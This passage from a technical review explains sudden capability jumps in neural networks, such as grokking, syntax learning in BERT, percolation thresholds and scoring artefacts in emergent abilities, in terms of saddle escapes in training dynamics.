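If u and v start very small, the network first memorises the training examples. Each mᵢ settles at 1/(1 + λ), and the output for a new example stays close to zero. Weight decay leaves an error of about λ on each training example, so at λ = 0.01 the first sum, which is the training loss, falls from 5 to 0.0005. Together, the ten errors push u and v up faster than weight decay shrinks them, so u and v grow at a rate of about 9λ. If they are ten times smaller when this growth begins, they take about 26 units of time longer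 to become large at the same λ.

The memorising solution is a saddle of the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty. Without weight decay, it is a minimum, and the network stays there. A saddle account of grokking like the one in *Feature Lottery?* may therefore need to include the penalty in the landscape it describes. The example also fits the rival explanation, in which an efficient circuit replaces one that memorises, because uv needs only one pair of weights where memorising needs ten. The two explanations can describe the same event.

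Other causes are possible. In their position paper, Nam and colleagues review work in which the relative sizes of the layers control grokking. Grokking also occurs outside small algorithmic tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites experiments by Abramov and colleagues that produced it in questions that require combining several real-world facts.

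### Syntax in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a full-sized language model, on books and Wikipedia. BERT is a 12-layer transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Its loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps with every random seed, well after the learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000.

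During the drop, some heads began to attend to grammatically related words, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". Shortly afterwards, still during the drop, the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes remained abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures instead of accuracy.

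Chen and colleagues tested whether the attention pattern causes the grammatical ability by adding a loss term that rewarded or penalised attention between related words. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
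| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sharp rise in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the ability depends on it. Rewarding syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but made the final model much worse, so it must compete with something else useful. With the penalty, the loss dropped at around step 6,000, as the model learned another strategy.

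These experiments are weaker evidence about whether a saddle is involved. The added term gives the attention weights a gradient even where the ordinary loss gives them none, so rewarding the pattern would speed up its formation with or without a saddle.

The brief penalty is more informative, and it counts against the simplest saddle account. If syntactic attention grew exponentially from a small random start, suppressing it for 3,000 steps should have delayed it. Instead, it appeared earlier and more strongly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned other features during those steps that later helped it form the pattern. A saddle account would need an escape rate that depends on those features. The improvement in the loss was no longer significant with longer training.

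Applying the penalty for longer delayed the pattern and eventually prevented it from forming, even after the researchers removed the penalty. The final model was worst when they removed the penalty while the model was learning the other strategy. In the diagonal linear network, learning one of two correlated inputs can likewise leave the other with no gradient. That could explain why one strategy blocks the other, but not why removing the penalty mid-transition produced the worst model.

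### When the data reach a threshold

A transition can also occur because the network has trained on enough different examples to connect them. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sentences from an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties. Both are divided into ten classes, and an entity can have only properties from its own class. The training sentences include only some of the valid entity-property pairs, so the model has to infer the classes.

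If the data contain "the man is tall", "the lawyer is tall" and "the man is calm", a model could infer that lawyers can be calm too. The sentences link "lawyer" to "man" through "tall", and "man" to "calm". The researchers compare learning a class to percolation, in which adding random links to a network suddenly joins many small clusters into one large one.

The threshold is easy to derive. Suppose a class has E entities and K properties, and each possible link is present with probability p. An entity then has about pK properties, and each of those belongs to about pE entities. Going from an entity to its properties and back reaches about p²EK others. If this number is below one, the chain soon dies out, and if it is above one, it keeps spreading. The threshold is therefore

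p = 1/√(EK),

which corresponds to √(EK) links. With 90 entities and 1,800 properties in each class, about 400 links are enough.

The theory predicts that the transition time grows as √K, where K is the number of properties, so the transition should come twice as late with four times as many properties. In the experiments, the model's ability to match entities with descriptive properties did start to improve after a number of steps proportional to √K. The time taken to learn the grammar did not depend on K. When the task was to put scrambled descriptive sentences in order, the transition time grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

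The theory also covers only one of the transitions. The model learned grammar after about 100 steps. At around step 1,000 it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and the loss dropped. The change that percolation is meant to explain came at around step 10,000 and caused only a small drop in the loss on some tasks. By then the model had probably seen far more than the 4,000 or so links that the ten classes need. So percolation predicts how the transition time scales, but something else, possibly a saddle escape or a weak gradient, must determine how many examples it takes to learn each link.

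Two experiments would separate percolation from a saddle.

| Change | Percolation | Saddle escape |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights, same data | No direct effect | Later transition |
| More training on the same pairs, with too few links | No transition | The transition can still occur |

### Longer training and larger models

All the gains described so far happen while one network trains, but the best-known sudden gains in language models appear when networks of different sizes are compared. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Berti and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

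Each of those numbers comes from a separate model at the end of its training. A saddle escape happens within a single run, so it can only indirectly explain a jump between model sizes. Larger models might escape sooner and finish more stages in the time available. In linear attention, for instance, adding heads shortens the plateaus.

A small model might also lack the units it needs for the ability. It then ends training at a solution that would be a saddle in a larger model. Training the small model for longer would give it the ability in the first case but not in the second.

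Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues (2025) that supports an explanation based on capacity. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models learned almost none of the biographical facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The study's explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which goes first to whatever reduces the loss most. On this account, the jump in facts learned between model sizes reflects the best use of that capacity and doesn't require a plateau during training.

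### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each of an answer's five tokens right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit with probability p⁵, while the average number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

| Probability of getting each token right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
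|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next, but the exact-match score rises by 0.05 in the first step and by 0.41 in the last. Small tests exaggerate the effect. If a model's true accuracy is 0.5%, it will score zero on a 100-question test about 61% of the time.

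When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two measures. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the correct option is the most probable one. For another model family, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the models by the probability of the correct option.

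A saddle escape should produce a sudden drop in the loss on the task, so a jump that disappears under a continuous measure is not evidence of an escape.

### Replies to the argument about scoring

Some critics object to the replacement measures. Lubana and colleagues note that if the right answer is 21, counting wrong digits treats 22 and 11 as equally good. A smooth curve on such a measure may show that answers look more like the right one, without much progress in arithmetic. Berti and colleagues add that the criterion for a jump was strict. It required the total change to be more than 100 times the typical change between neighbouring sizes, so scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, with a ratio of only 8.5, would not qualify.

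In other replies, jumps remain even with continuous measures. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold and then rose quickly, even when they measured the probability of the correct answer. The threshold was about the same for all three sizes. The transitions that Gu and colleagues studied also appeared in the validation loss. However, Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models with equal losses but very different abilities after a shift in the data, so a loss threshold isn't a general law.

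Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition with model size on any of twelve benchmarks. Averaging over so many models would blur jumps that occur at different sizes in different families, so this result describes the typical trend and does not rule out jumps within a single family.

A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, also described by Berti and colleagues, helps explain why the evidence conflicts. It trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random seeds. Near the size where a jump seemed to occur, the runs fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A curve with one run per size could look sharp or gradual depending on which group each run landed in. Experiments with 80 seeds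 on two Qwen language models also produced separate groups, even under a continuous measure of loss.

Saddle escapes could produce two groups like these. Suppose a weight v follows the equation dv/dt = v² from linear attention and counts as learned when it reaches 1. A run that starts at 0.010 gets there at about time 99, and one that starts at 0.009 gets there at about time 110. If training stops at time 105, the first run has succeeded, while the second has reached only 0.16. If this is the cause, the failed runs should succeed with a little more training, and larger starting weights should help. If they ended in a worse minimum, more training wouldn't help.

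### Many S-curves under a smooth loss

The total loss of a language model usually falls smoothly during training, often close to a power law, but the model can still learn individual skills suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, showed how a smooth curve can be the sum of many sudden gains.

In their model, each example needs exactly one skill, and the k-th most common skill occurs with a frequency pₖ proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Each skill has its own pair of weights, so its strength follows the S-curve of a single mode in a linear network, at a speed proportional to pₖ. Rare skills therefore come later, at times proportional to k^(α+1). By time t, the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/(α+1)) skills. The loss that remains comes from the rarer ones, and adding up their frequencies gives

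loss ∝ t^(−α/(α+1)).

The table shows how the steps disappear when α = 1. The frequencies are then proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the loss should fall as 1/√t. Every skill starts at a millionth of its final strength. One unit of time is how long the most common skill takes to become half learned, and within a group, each row's time is 1.5 times that of the row before.

| Time | Share of the initial loss that remains | Fall since the previous row |
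|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.392 | |
| 3 | 0.383 | 2% |
| 4.5 | 0.243 | 36% |
| | | |
| 100 | 0.058 | |
| 150 | 0.048 | 18% |
| 225 | 0.039 | 18% |

Early on, the loss has a clear plateau and then drops as the model learns the second skill. By time 100, the model is learning the tenth skill and the loss follows the power law closely, although each skill still has the same S-curve. One reason the steps fade is that later skills overlap. Each skill takes about 32% of its waiting time to rise from 10% to 90%, and from the seventh skill onwards, the next one follows sooner than that. The other reason is that each new skill removes a smaller share of the remaining loss, about 1/k for the k-th skill.

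Nam and colleagues tested the model on a network with 1,000 hidden units. Each example had 32 random bits and a label that selected one of five tasks. Each task was to say whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. After they fitted one constant to a network that learned a single task, the formula predicted when the five-task network would begin to learn each task. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning them, because several neurons contributed to each skill and grew at different speeds. A transformer with α = 0.9 also followed the predicted order, with starting times proportional to k^1.9, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long to begin as the first.

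The same model also illustrates sudden gains across network sizes. The network needed about four hidden units for each skill and tended to use them for the most common skills first. Scores on the fifth skill alone would therefore jump between networks with 16 and 20 hidden units, even if all of them were fully trained.

It also suggests why an ability might appear at a fixed value of the loss. If models of different sizes learn the same skills in the same order, they learn each skill at the same total loss. In the table, the model learns the second skill as the remaining share falls from 0.38 to 0.24, however long that takes.

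A smooth power law isn't evidence for hidden saddles either. Suppose each skill has a single weight instead of a pair, so that its error shrinks as e^(−pₖt), without a plateau or saddle. The error still depends only on pₖt, so the total loss falls with the same exponent. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to track each skill's loss separately and change the starting weights. Dividing the starting weights by ten delays each skill with a pair of weights by an amount proportional to 1/pₖ, so the rarest skills are delayed the most, but it has almost no effect on skills with single weights.
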